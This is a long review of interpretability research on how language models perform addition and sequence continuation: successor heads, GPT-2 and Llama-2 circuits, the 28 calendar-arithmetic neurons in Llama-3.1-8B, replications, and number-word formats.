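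Research on a related task fits the idea of computing first and adjusting later. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt give answers that are one too high, such as 1+1=3. With four examples, the researchers traced Llama-3 8B's behaviour to several groups of attention heads. One group, which they named "function induction" heads, picks up the extra 1 from the examples and applies it to the new sum. These heads are in layers 23 and 26 of 32, well after layer 16, where Nikankin and colleagues could first read out the answers to plain sums.

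This suggests that the model computes the ordinary sum and then changes it, though the position of the heads alone doesn't prove this. The task is also easier than the one in the comment, because the plus sign is visible and the model only has to infer the extra 1. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model would use its addition features when only the examples indicate that it should add.

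### Replications in other models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the *Polymer* graph, the two tables or "(4 + 5) * 3" in an open model. No one seems to have published a graph of addition in these contexts for a model newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku either. The evidence for this feature comes from one model, one transcoder and one research group.

Suitable tools have been available since at least May 2025, when Anthropic released its library with support for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The behaviours it highlighted were multi-step reasoning and the representation of several languages. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, makes a graph from a single prompt, and lets users change features to test what they find. More recent work includes *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language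 Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

Researchers have used these tools to reproduce other results. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report, in a joint review by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, that Gemma-2 2B also identifies Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. They also show a graph for a French question about antonyms. The review lists no example of addition in citations or tables. By then, users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs, so someone may have tried the citation example without publishing the result.

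The closest replication with years in ordinary text involves comparing numbers rather than adding them. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 Small to study how the model completes spans of years. For "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to choose a number above 11. According to the joint review, one feature is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers while suppressing smaller ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the first year is. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. GPT-2 therefore also appears to combine narrow rules outside plain arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't test whether it uses the same rules for sums.

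Llama-3.1-8B shows a partial parallel for addition itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the model's attention with a larger set of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. On prompts such as "36 + 62 =", the researchers found a family of these heads that fetch operands according to simple rules. They displayed the rules in operand plots and noted that the rules resemble heuristics other researchers have found in neurons. Because the prompts were all written sums, the result is evidence that a second model uses narrow rules for addition, but not that it reuses them in other contexts.

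It may not be possible to reproduce the *Polymer* graph exactly in every model. Haiku outputs "995" as one token, but Gemma 2 outputs one digit at a time, so it would predict the final 5 only after outputting 199. The size of the answer would matter less by then, because the earlier digits are already in the text. A small model may also have too little information about the journal to get the year right. Anthropic also estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

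Even a successful replication might not show exactly what the model reuses. According to the joint review, the lookup table may be a product of the transcoder, which can "shatter" geometric structures such as the helix. If the feature for 6 and 9 is a fragment of a rotation, Haiku may be reusing the whole rotation in citations. The replacement experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because a table and a rotation both predict that 9 + 9 ends in 8.

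Each graph covers only one prompt, so the reviewers suggest developing methods that merge graphs from many prompts. Such methods could show which features recur across sums, citations and tables, and whether the connections between those features stay the same.

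## Attention heads that find the next item in many sequences

Before researchers traced addition in Haiku, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR in 2024) described attention heads that move an item one step forward in several kinds of sequence. When such a head takes in "Monday", it raises the score of "Tuesday". The same head also turns "three" into "four" and "March" into "April". This is a very limited kind of addition, since it always adds 1, but it works on words that have little in common apart from their order.

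### What the head's weights do

An attention head multiplies the information it takes from a token by a fixed matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Gould and colleagues identified successor heads from this matrix, without running the model on whole texts. For a token x, they computed

scores(x) = U · W · MLP₀(e(x))

where e(x) is the token's starting vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W is the head's matrix, and U converts the result into a score for every token. If x is "Monday", a successor head should give "Tuesday" a high score. A head's successor score is the share of tested items for which the next item comes out on top.

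The researchers tested eight types of token, including numerals, number words, days, months and letters. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. These models differ in design and training data, so the heads are not specific to one network.

The successor score describes what a head would do if it attended to a single item. To test whether a model relies on such a head in practice, the researchers ablated head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B on passages from the Pile, the mixed text used to train Pythia. The head helped the model continue sequences, and it mattered in all 64 numbered lists they tested. But it also had other functions in ordinary text, such as completing acronyms and copying earlier words. Like many neurons, the head is polysemantic, so its activity alone doesn't show that the model is counting.

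### Editing the last digit

Gould and colleagues found evidence that one matrix handles all these sequences by using something they share, rather than by storing many separate pairs such as Monday and Tuesday. They could split the vector that the head reads for an item into a part for the item's position and a part for its type. For example, adding the part for "2" to the part for "month" gave a vector that the model decoded as "February".

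They also found ten features for position modulo 10. The feature for 4 fits "4", "24" and "fourth", and also "April", the fourth month. To test whether the head uses these features, they edited an item's vector before giving it to the head. An edit that changes 24 into 27 is

x′ = x(24) − f₄ + f₇

where f₄ and f₇ are the features for remainders 4 and 7. If the edit works, the head should promote 28. The same edit to "April" should make the head treat it as "July" and promote "August".

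Counting only edits that raised the digit, the edits succeeded in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The method failed for days and letters.

The rate may be lower for months because these features can't distinguish January from November, which both have remainder 1, or February from December, which both have remainder 2. The failure on days is more important for the question of reuse. The head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", but apparently not with the features that work for numbers. Days are not numbered as consistently as months, since some calendars start the week on Sunday, and people rarely refer to letters by number. A single head can therefore serve several sequences without using the same internal code for all of them.

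Like Haiku's lookup table, the ten features may be parts of a circle with period 10. Replacing f₄ with f₇ would then move the item three steps around the circle, so the edits would work the same way whether the features are separate or parts of a circle.

### The whole circuit in GPT-2

To continue "February, March, April", a model must recognise the sequence, find its last member and then move one step forward. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023, published at EMNLP 2024), Lan, Torr and Barez looked for all the parts of the model involved in this process. They compared sequences of numerals, number words and months, using only positions 1 to 12. They gave GPT-2 Small 1,536 prompts per task. A typical prompt was "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in".

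They scored each reduced version of the model by

performance = [L(next) − L(last)] in the reduced model / [L(next) − L(last)] in the full model

where L(next) is the score of the correct item and L(last) is the score of the last item shown. They went through the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time and replaced each one's activity with its average on prompts whose items were in random order. If performance stayed above 80%, they left the part out, and they repeated the process until they could remove nothing more.

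Four heads were important in all three of the resulting circuits, and a fifth was important for the two kinds of number. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers removed each head from the circuit (4.4 means head 4 in layer 4):

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | recognises repeated words | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | links items of the same type | 28% | 19% | not in circuit |
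| 4.4 | links neighbouring items in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | passes the sequence to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | promotes the next item | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 0.1 probably responds to the repeated words "born in" in the prompts rather than to sequences, since earlier research found that it responds to repetition. Heads 4.4 and 9.1 are better evidence of a shared method. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, head 4.4 linked the months with one another but did not link the numerals.

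Head 9.1 is a successor head for numbers. It promoted the next item for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97 and for 91% of the number words. After 78, its three strongest outputs were 79, 80 and 81, so it promotes larger numbers in general as well as the next one. This bias would make edits to smaller digits harder, which may be why Gould and colleagues' success rates are limited to edits to larger digits.

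Given "August", head 9.1 promotes "eighth" and "ninth". It does not promote the next month at all, even though removing it damages the months circuit more than the other two circuits. Lan and colleagues found no other head that gives the next ordinal for a month, and even head 9.1 does so for only 31% of months. GPT-2 may therefore treat months partly as numbers, but another part of the model has to produce the name "September".

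The MLP in layer 9 could be the part that produces the next item. When the researchers converted the residual stream into token scores after each MLP, the top token usually changed from the last item in the prompt after layer 8 to the next item in the sequence after layer 9. This happened in 99.7% of the prompts with numerals, 91% with number words and 97% with months. The attention heads in layer 9 also run between these two measurements, so the change could partly be due to head 9.1. But removing MLP 9 from the full model reduced performance by 71 to 84%, compared with 9 to 44% for removing head 9.1.

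### How far the circuits overlap

A shared head doesn't guarantee that one circuit can do another's task. Lan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the circuit for one task and running it on all three:

| Parts kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals circuit | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number-word circuit | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months circuit | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Circuit for who receives an object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

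The percentages compare score differences, not accuracy, so removing parts that favour the wrong item can raise them above 100%. The last row shows that not every set of important parts would work.

The circuits for numerals and number words both continue sequences of months at least as well as the full model, but the months circuit does poorly with numbers. Nearly all of the numerals circuit also belongs to the number-word circuit, which needs additional heads. Three heads, 0.5, 7.10 and 10.7, appear only in the months circuit. The importance of the shared heads also varies between tasks. Removing head 9.1 from the full model, where other parts can compensate, reduced performance by 9% for numerals and 44% for months.

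Sharing also declined for less similar sequences. Descending sequences and the alphabet had more differences from the three main tasks than similarities to them.

Llama-2-7B has heads with similar roles. Head 5.25 recognises items in order, and head 20.17 promotes the next item. Head 20.17's successor score is only 33%, but that is far above the average of 0.46% across all 1,024 heads. Removing this head reduced performance by 57% for numerals, 40% for number words and 27% for months. A third important head, 16.0, has no clear role. Only 16 of the 86 attention heads in the numerals circuit also belong to both the number-word and month circuits. Most of the MLP layers were also necessary, but sharing whole layers is weak evidence of reuse. The three tasks therefore share a few influential heads, but their circuits are otherwise largely different.

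### Later tests

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the method of reading a head's function from its weights. They covered 20 relations, including country to capital and year to following year. Removing the heads with the highest scores for the year relation from Pythia-12B reduced accuracy on that task from 92% to 0%, but reduced accuracy on other tasks only from 83% to 79%. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on the year task at 87%. Their results also confirm that heads often have several functions.

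Successor heads contribute to at least one task that doesn't require the next item. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that these heads help Pythia models complete a span of years with a later year. A bias toward larger numbers is useful there, since any later year is correct.

The most direct recent test seems to be by Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, who gave three models with about a billion active parameters 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The models got between 76% and 81% right. Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the last item shown, as a successor head should, and compared their removal with that of random heads in the same layers. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

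| Model | Selected heads | Random heads (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 |
| OLMo 1B | 81 | 58 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 | 21 |

In OLMo, all five selected heads were in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads is destructive. In OLMoE, removing eight heads that attend to the previous token reduced accuracy by 58 points, far more than removing the supposed successor heads did. Xu concludes that models of similar ability can rely on different kinds of heads for the same task.

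This doesn't refute the earlier findings, because Xu chose heads by where they attend, whereas Gould and colleagues chose them by what they output. A head that attends to "Monday" can copy it or do something unrelated instead of producing "Tuesday". In Pythia 1B, the top-ranked head gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the last item. The experiment shows that attention patterns are a poor way to find successor heads, but it doesn't show whether heads with high successor scores matter in these three models.

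*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes another kind of counting head. When a model has to write a sentence of a given length, the effect of three heads in layer 18 grows as the sentence approaches that length. These heads track how much remains to be written rather than converting one item into the next.

### From one step to any number of steps

Moving one step is a simpler operation than adding an arbitrary number. Suppose a model places the months on a circle, 30° apart. If (x, y) is the position of one month, the next is at

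x′ = x cos 30° − y sin 30°

y′ = x sin 30° + y cos 30°

The sines and cosines here are constants, so a fixed matrix like the one in an attention head can do the whole calculation. In "four months after March", the angle depends on another word in the prompt, so the model has to multiply information about "four" by information about "March", as in the Clock algorithm. The head's fixed matrix can't do that by itself. If the model uses a table instead, it needs 12 entries for the next month but 144 for every offset from 1 to 12.

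A model could in principle apply a successor head's operation four times, but each application would have to happen in a later layer than the previous one. The experiments on successor heads give no evidence that models do this.

Lan and colleagues tested whether larger steps depend on the same parts. In Llama-2-7B, they switched off all the attention heads in one of the three circuits, usually 80 to 90 heads. The model then failed on 96 to 100% of sequences that rise by 2, 3, 10 or 100, and on 92 to 100% of additions and subtractions with two-digit numbers. Switching off 100 random heads made it fail on 4 to 28% of the sequences and 20 to 33% of the calculations.

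The comparison with random heads may overstate how specific the overlap is. The researchers chose the circuit heads because they were important for a task, so they probably include heads that matter for many tasks, while most random heads matter little for any task. Removing heads that are important for an unrelated task would have been a stricter control.

The same paper used questions such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" Llama-2-7B answered only 43 of 100 correctly. Removing heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 made it fail on 37% of those 43, while removing three random heads made it fail on 13%. In the example above, the answer changed from May to November. Removing one of the three heads alone was not enough to change the answer. The model may have failed because it could no longer recognise months, so the result doesn't show that the successor head does the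 adding.

Lan and colleagues speculate that the model converts the month to a number, adds, and converts the result back. Head 9.1's output of "ninth" for "August" fits this idea, though the head is in a different model and the example covers only an offset of one. Testing the idea for other offsets requires varying both the month and the number added, as Feucht and colleagues did in Llama-3.1-8B.

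## Months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B

If a language model arranges the months in order around a circle, the natural way to answer "What month is six months after August?" would be to start at August and turn halfway round to February. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) gave reasons to expect this. It reported circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B depend on such circles when they answer questions about dates.

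Feucht and colleagues tested the guess on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model takes a less direct route. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does the addition in one layer, with neurons that it also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. The paper appeared in May 2026 and is listed in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

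### A circle for the starting month

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activity into features. They grouped features that point in similar directions and looked at the activity each group accounts for. In one group, the months lay in calendar order around a circle, and in Mistral 7B the word "winter" fell between December and January.

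They then gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", with every month and every offset from one to twelve. Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 right and Mistral 7B got 125. On 49 similar questions about weekdays, Llama got 29 right and Mistral got 31. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 10 of the month questions and 8 of the weekday ones right, so a model can have a circle of months without being able to calculate with it.

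To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the activity at the token for the starting month. They trained a probe to find the circle within the five directions in which the activity varies most. They then moved the month to another position on the circle, such as from April to July, and set everything else at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activity at that token. In Mistral 7B's weekday task, they also tried positions throughout the circle's plane and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

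The circle therefore encodes the starting month, but this doesn't show that the model adds by rotating around it. If we change April to July before the calculation, the model should count from July whether it rotates, looks up the answer or converts months to numbers. Engels and colleagues traced the calculation to MLP layers at the last token, but they didn't work out what those layers do.

### Questions that run past the end of the cycle

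Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, with offsets of up to two full cycles (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours). For comparison, they also gave it all sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. These are its accuracies, counting January and Monday as 1:

| Task | Prompts | All prompts | Offsets up to one cycle | Total within the cycle | Total past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
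| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 81.9% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 97.0% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Plain sums | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – | – |

Nearly all the mistakes occur when the count runs past the end of the cycle. With offsets of up to 12 months, the model correctly answers all 66 questions that stay within the year, but only about two-thirds of the 78 that cross into the next one. If the model found the answer by rotating around a circle, the step from December to January would be like any other, so Feucht and colleagues take the errors as a sign that it treats the months as having a start and an end.

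The pattern may depend on how the question is asked. The closely related Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 month questions from Engels and colleagues, who worded them differently and compared only the scores of valid answers. Interventions inside the model are better evidence than this pattern.

### Finding a variable in a few directions

The question "What month is two months after April?" involves a starting month, an offset and an answer. Feucht and colleagues looked for each of these in the residual stream with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a small set of directions to capture one chosen variable. Suppose they copy activity from "six months after October" into "two months after April", but only along those directions. If the directions hold the starting month, the model should answer as if asked for "two months after October" and say December.

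The copying step is

h_new = h + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh)

where h is the vector in the prompt being changed and h_source is the vector in the prompt supplying the activity. R is a matrix with k columns, one for each direction, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h along these directions. The formula replaces those k coordinates and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Training adjusts R, while the model itself stays fixed, to make the predicted answer as likely as possible. The researchers allowed up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096.

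They scored each set of directions by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. For each task, they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on another 512. The table shows the best scores at the last token in layer 18. The scores for the inputs are from just before that layer's MLP, and those for the answer are from just after it.

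| Task | Starting item | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% (first operand) | 63.8% (second operand) | 96.6% |

Just before the MLP, the researchers can change either the starting month or the offset without changing the other. Just after the MLP, the score for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, and the answer becomes available. This happens at the same MLP in all four tasks, which suggests that it combines the two inputs in each. In plain sums, the operands are harder to change separately, perhaps because the model has already partly merged them.

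A high score could partly come from the training, which searches for directions that produce the expected answer. Testing on new pairs doesn't rule this out. The researchers used only prompts that the model answers correctly, and for months there are fewer than 200 of these, so the same prompts must appear in both training and test pairs.

The researchers also looked for circles using the method from Engels and colleagues. At the token for the starting item, they found a circle in most layers. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although they could already change the answer after layer 18. If the model had reached February by rotating around a circle of months, that circle should have been there when the inputs combined. But the probes searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they could have missed a circle in other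 directions.

### Exchanging activity between dates and sums

If layer 18 produces an ordinary number, activity copied from a sum should work in a question about months, and vice versa. This is a harder test than the ones behind the scores above, because the researchers trained the directions for each task separately and never trained them to transfer anything between tasks. To test this, they combined the directions for the answers to both tasks and copied the activity along all of them.

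At layer 18, copying from sums such as "6+8=" into questions about dates gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, it succeeded about as often as the model normally answers questions with the same totals correctly. It worked less well for larger sums, where the model also makes most of its ordinary mistakes. The model did not answer "14" when the question was about months, so the later layers convert a number into a month even when the number comes from a prompt that mentions no months.

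Copying activity in the opposite direction, from date questions into sums, also tested whether the model had kept the full total. Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September and share a position on a circle of twelve months. Activity copied from questions with such totals produced different numbers in the sum, so the model could not have been using only that position. The experiment never raised the probability of a month.

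The copied activity produced the predicted total in more than 60% of cases, if we count answers that were exactly 100 too high. Copying from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and the larger number was occasionally more probable. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never represents the hundreds in these tasks, because the totals are always small. This fits a circular code, since 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

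The researchers also copied activity from month questions that the model gets wrong into a sum. For "twenty months after October", the total is 10 + 20 = 30 and the correct answer is June. The correct total appeared in 63% of these interventions, so many of the wrong answers come from a mistake after the addition.

The results for weekdays, which have no standard numbering, are less clear. When the researchers counted Monday as 1, the totals they copied into sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. In a separate steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and 0 and 10 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the only ones used to steer weekdays. But the researchers chose both numberings to fit the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, so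 the transfers for months and hours are better evidence.

### Steering with directions from plain sums

Feucht and colleagues next asked whether the Fourier features that represent a sum also control which month the model outputs. They trained probes on plain sums with operands from 1 to 199 to recover the sine and cosine of the sum for every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal was strong but less distinct for longer periods, and of these the researchers used 50 and 100, partly because they fit a base-10 system. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the sums also lay on circles with these base-10 periods.

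To steer the model towards a total n′, they set its position on each circle to

cosine coordinate = α · r · cos(2πn′/T)

sine coordinate = α · r · sin(2πn′/T)

where r is the original distance from the centre and α is the strength of the intervention. They used 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for months and hours, and added 100 for plain sums. A total of 6 should give June whatever month and offset the question contains.

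Averaged over all prompts, the intended answer received high probability in each task. The probes had never been trained on months or weekdays, so this is good evidence that dates and sums use the same directions. But the researchers had to set α to 10, placing each position ten times as far from the centre as usual. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the steering had to be so strong.

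### The 28 neurons

Neither transfer nor steering shows that the same neurons do the work, so Feucht and colleagues looked for the individual neurons in layer 18 that write the answer. For each neuron, they measured how much of its output vector d lies along the directions R they had found for the answer:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only along those directions. With 16 directions out of 4,096, a random vector would score about 0.06. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 after looking at the distribution for plain sums, where 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, exceed it.

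They then applied the same threshold to the directions for the other tasks. It selected 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28, and 26 for hours, 25 of them among the 28. In the tasks with smaller totals, neurons with long periods fall below the threshold, and two neurons with a period of 100 pass it only for plain sums. We would expect this if all four tasks use the same system for adding but need different ranges of numbers.

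To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers set their activity to zero. They also did the reverse, leaving the 28 intact and setting every other neuron in the layer's MLP to zero. The rest of the model was unchanged. For the cyclic tasks, these figures cover offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 left in this layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
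| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons lowers accuracy far more than removing all of the other 14,000 or so in the layer, so it is unlikely that removing any 28 neurons would have the same effect. But the model still does much better than chance without these 28, so other parts of the network must also help produce the answer.

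When only the 28 neurons are left, most of the mistakes occur in sums where both operands are large. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold probably excludes some neurons with long periods that would help determine the size of the answer.

Reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity reduced accuracy even more than removing them did, to 3% on plain sums and 15% on months. Reversing a vector on a circle moves it to the opposite side, so these neurons would then support the wrong answers.

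The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 41% to 22% on a prompt that mentions a deadline a certain number of days away, and from 86% to 48% on one that puts the question about hours in a remark about learning 24-hour time in the military. Accuracy fell less, from 19% to 13%, on a question about when a pregnant woman will give birth, but the model rarely gets that question right even with the neurons intact.

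### How the neurons add 18 and 4

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A period-5 neuron, for example, responds in a pattern that repeats whenever the total rises by 5, and its output vector lies mostly in the plane of the period-5 circle. The researchers found similar patterns of activity in all four tasks. Neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". It also responds to "seventeen hours after 16:00", where both inputs are 10 higher.

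For "four hours after 18:00", the model has to calculate 18 + 4 = 22. On the circles for the four shortest periods, the correct positions are:

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum of angles | Remainder of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, or 36° | 2 |

The neurons in each group produce these angles together, so no single neuron has to calculate one. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which we can picture as an arrow on the group's circle. The neuron's activity sets the arrow's length, and negative activity reverses its direction. The arrows in each group, six of them for period 5, add up to one that points roughly to the correct position. When the researchers kept the offset fixed and changed the starting hour, the combined arrow moved around the circle as the total changed.

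All these positions repeat after 20 steps, so the model needs the longer periods or some other measure of size to tell 22 from 2.

Each neuron can combine the inputs by multiplying them, as the Clock algorithm requires. Llama's MLP computes a neuron's activity as

activity = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where h is the incoming vector, g and u are two vectors belonging to the neuron, and SiLU is a function that keeps large positive values nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. One of these vectors can respond to the starting item and the other to the offset. In neuron 8887, for example, the first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

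By the researchers' measure, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this way in the task about hours, while the others respond to both inputs through both vectors. In plain addition, none of them divides the operands cleanly. So although the neurons write their results in the same way across tasks, the information reaching them is arranged somewhat differently.

### Why small periods sharpen the answer

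The short periods here probably guard against small errors on the larger circles, as they do in the helix, although Goodfire calls the reason for them an open question.

Feucht and colleagues tested this with the two neurons that have a period of 2. Neuron 10297 responds when an even and an odd number give an odd total, and neuron 1712 responds when two even numbers give an even total. The two neurons push the answer in opposite directions. When the researchers set just these two neurons to zero at the last token, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity.

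Months are convenient for this test because 12 is even, so subtracting it never changes whether a number is odd or even. For example, a total of 14 is even, and so is February's number, 2. With weekdays, the total can be even when the day's number is odd, because subtracting 7 from an even number gives an odd one.

### From 14 to February

The step that turns 14 into February remains unexplained. It happens after layer 18 and may produce the circle of months that appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues did not trace which parts of the model are involved.

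This step seems less reliable than the addition. For months, the model is right on all totals up to 12, on 68% of those in the next cycle of 12 and on 31% of those in the cycle after that. It makes few errors on plain sums of the same size. When it gives a wrong month, copying its activity from that problem into a plain sum often produces the right total.

The model also did poorly when the researchers posed the same operation in ordinary notation, asking it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a third. This was true for most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24. Even on totals that occur in the date tasks, it did worse than on the dates themselves. Engels and colleagues had likewise found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could answer questions about months but not plain sums modulo 7 or 12.

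The model may have learned to associate particular totals with particular months, without learning a general way to find remainders. That would explain why it does worse on totals such as 30, which people rarely use for months. But the experiments don't test this explanation, and the model might have a general procedure that the wording of the explicit questions doesn't trigger.

### Replications and objections

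Feucht and colleagues tested one model on questions that count forward. They did not ask which month is four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September. They also note that there are many cycles besides months, weekdays and hours.

As of October 2026, the only replication seems to be Yudin (2026), *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a set of experiments without peer review. Yudin trained new probes on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same six periods at layer 18. Steering with probes trained on plain sums produced the intended answer in 60% of cases for sums, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months. In a comparison of steering strengths, using 5 instead of 10 raised success from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months. The signal still had to be much stronger than normal, but part of the difficulty in the original experiment may have come from steering too strongly.

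Yudin's main objection is that the model hardly depends on this particular set of directions, even though they are enough to change the answer. Removing all twelve (a sine and a cosine for each period) from layer 18 reduced accuracy only slightly, from 69% to 67% on weekdays, 66% to 62% on months and 92% to 86% on sums. Yudin then found further directions in the same layer from which the same remainders could be read.

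Other figures in the same post are hard to reconcile with this one. Yudin trained probes for each layer and removed their twelve directions from one layer at a time. Removing them from layer 18 alone reduced weekday accuracy to about 25%, but removing such directions from all eight layers between 15 and 22 reduced it only to 29%. The post does not explain these differences, so it gives no reliable measure of how much the model depends on the circles. The original study is consistent with the general idea of duplicate routes, since the model still answered about half of the questions about hours without the 28 neurons.

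Yudin also reports preliminary results for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Only the probes for periods of 2 and 100 worked well, so the model may have a partial version of the mechanism or represent sums differently.

More recent work supports the view that the model doesn't do weekday arithmetic by rotating around the circle of weekdays. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps, in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between neighboring weekdays, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states.

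They also re-examined a finding by Engels and colleagues that adding "very early" or "very late" to a weekday in Mistral 7B moved it towards the day before or after. This suggested that positions between two weekdays might represent the time of day. In Llama, stating the hour moved a weekday by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway towards the next weekday changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

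Gupta and colleagues did not examine how the model adds days, and a model could still step between seven fixed positions. But their result removes one reason to expect rotation, since the model does not seem to use the positions between weekdays. It also fits Feucht and colleagues' account, in which the model only has to identify the weekday before converting it to a number.

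## Number words, other languages and checking sums

Llama-3.1-8B uses its addition neurons for calculations with months as well as for plain sums, but models don't always reuse what they have learned this widely. Many models that reliably complete "44 + 22 =" fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Some small models also label "5 + 8 = 16" as correct, although they answer 13 when completing the sum.

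### The same problems in digits and in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models from six families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits, and put every problem into four formats. They placed one solved example in the same format before each problem.

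| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits (Jaccard) | Approximate share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

To find the neurons responsible, de Varda and colleagues paired each problem with a version in which every plus was a minus and every minus a plus. They recorded the model's own answers to both versions, for example 66 for 44 + 22 and 22 for 44 − 22. For any prompt z, the model's preference between the two answers is

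m(z) = log P(66 | z) − log P(22 | z)

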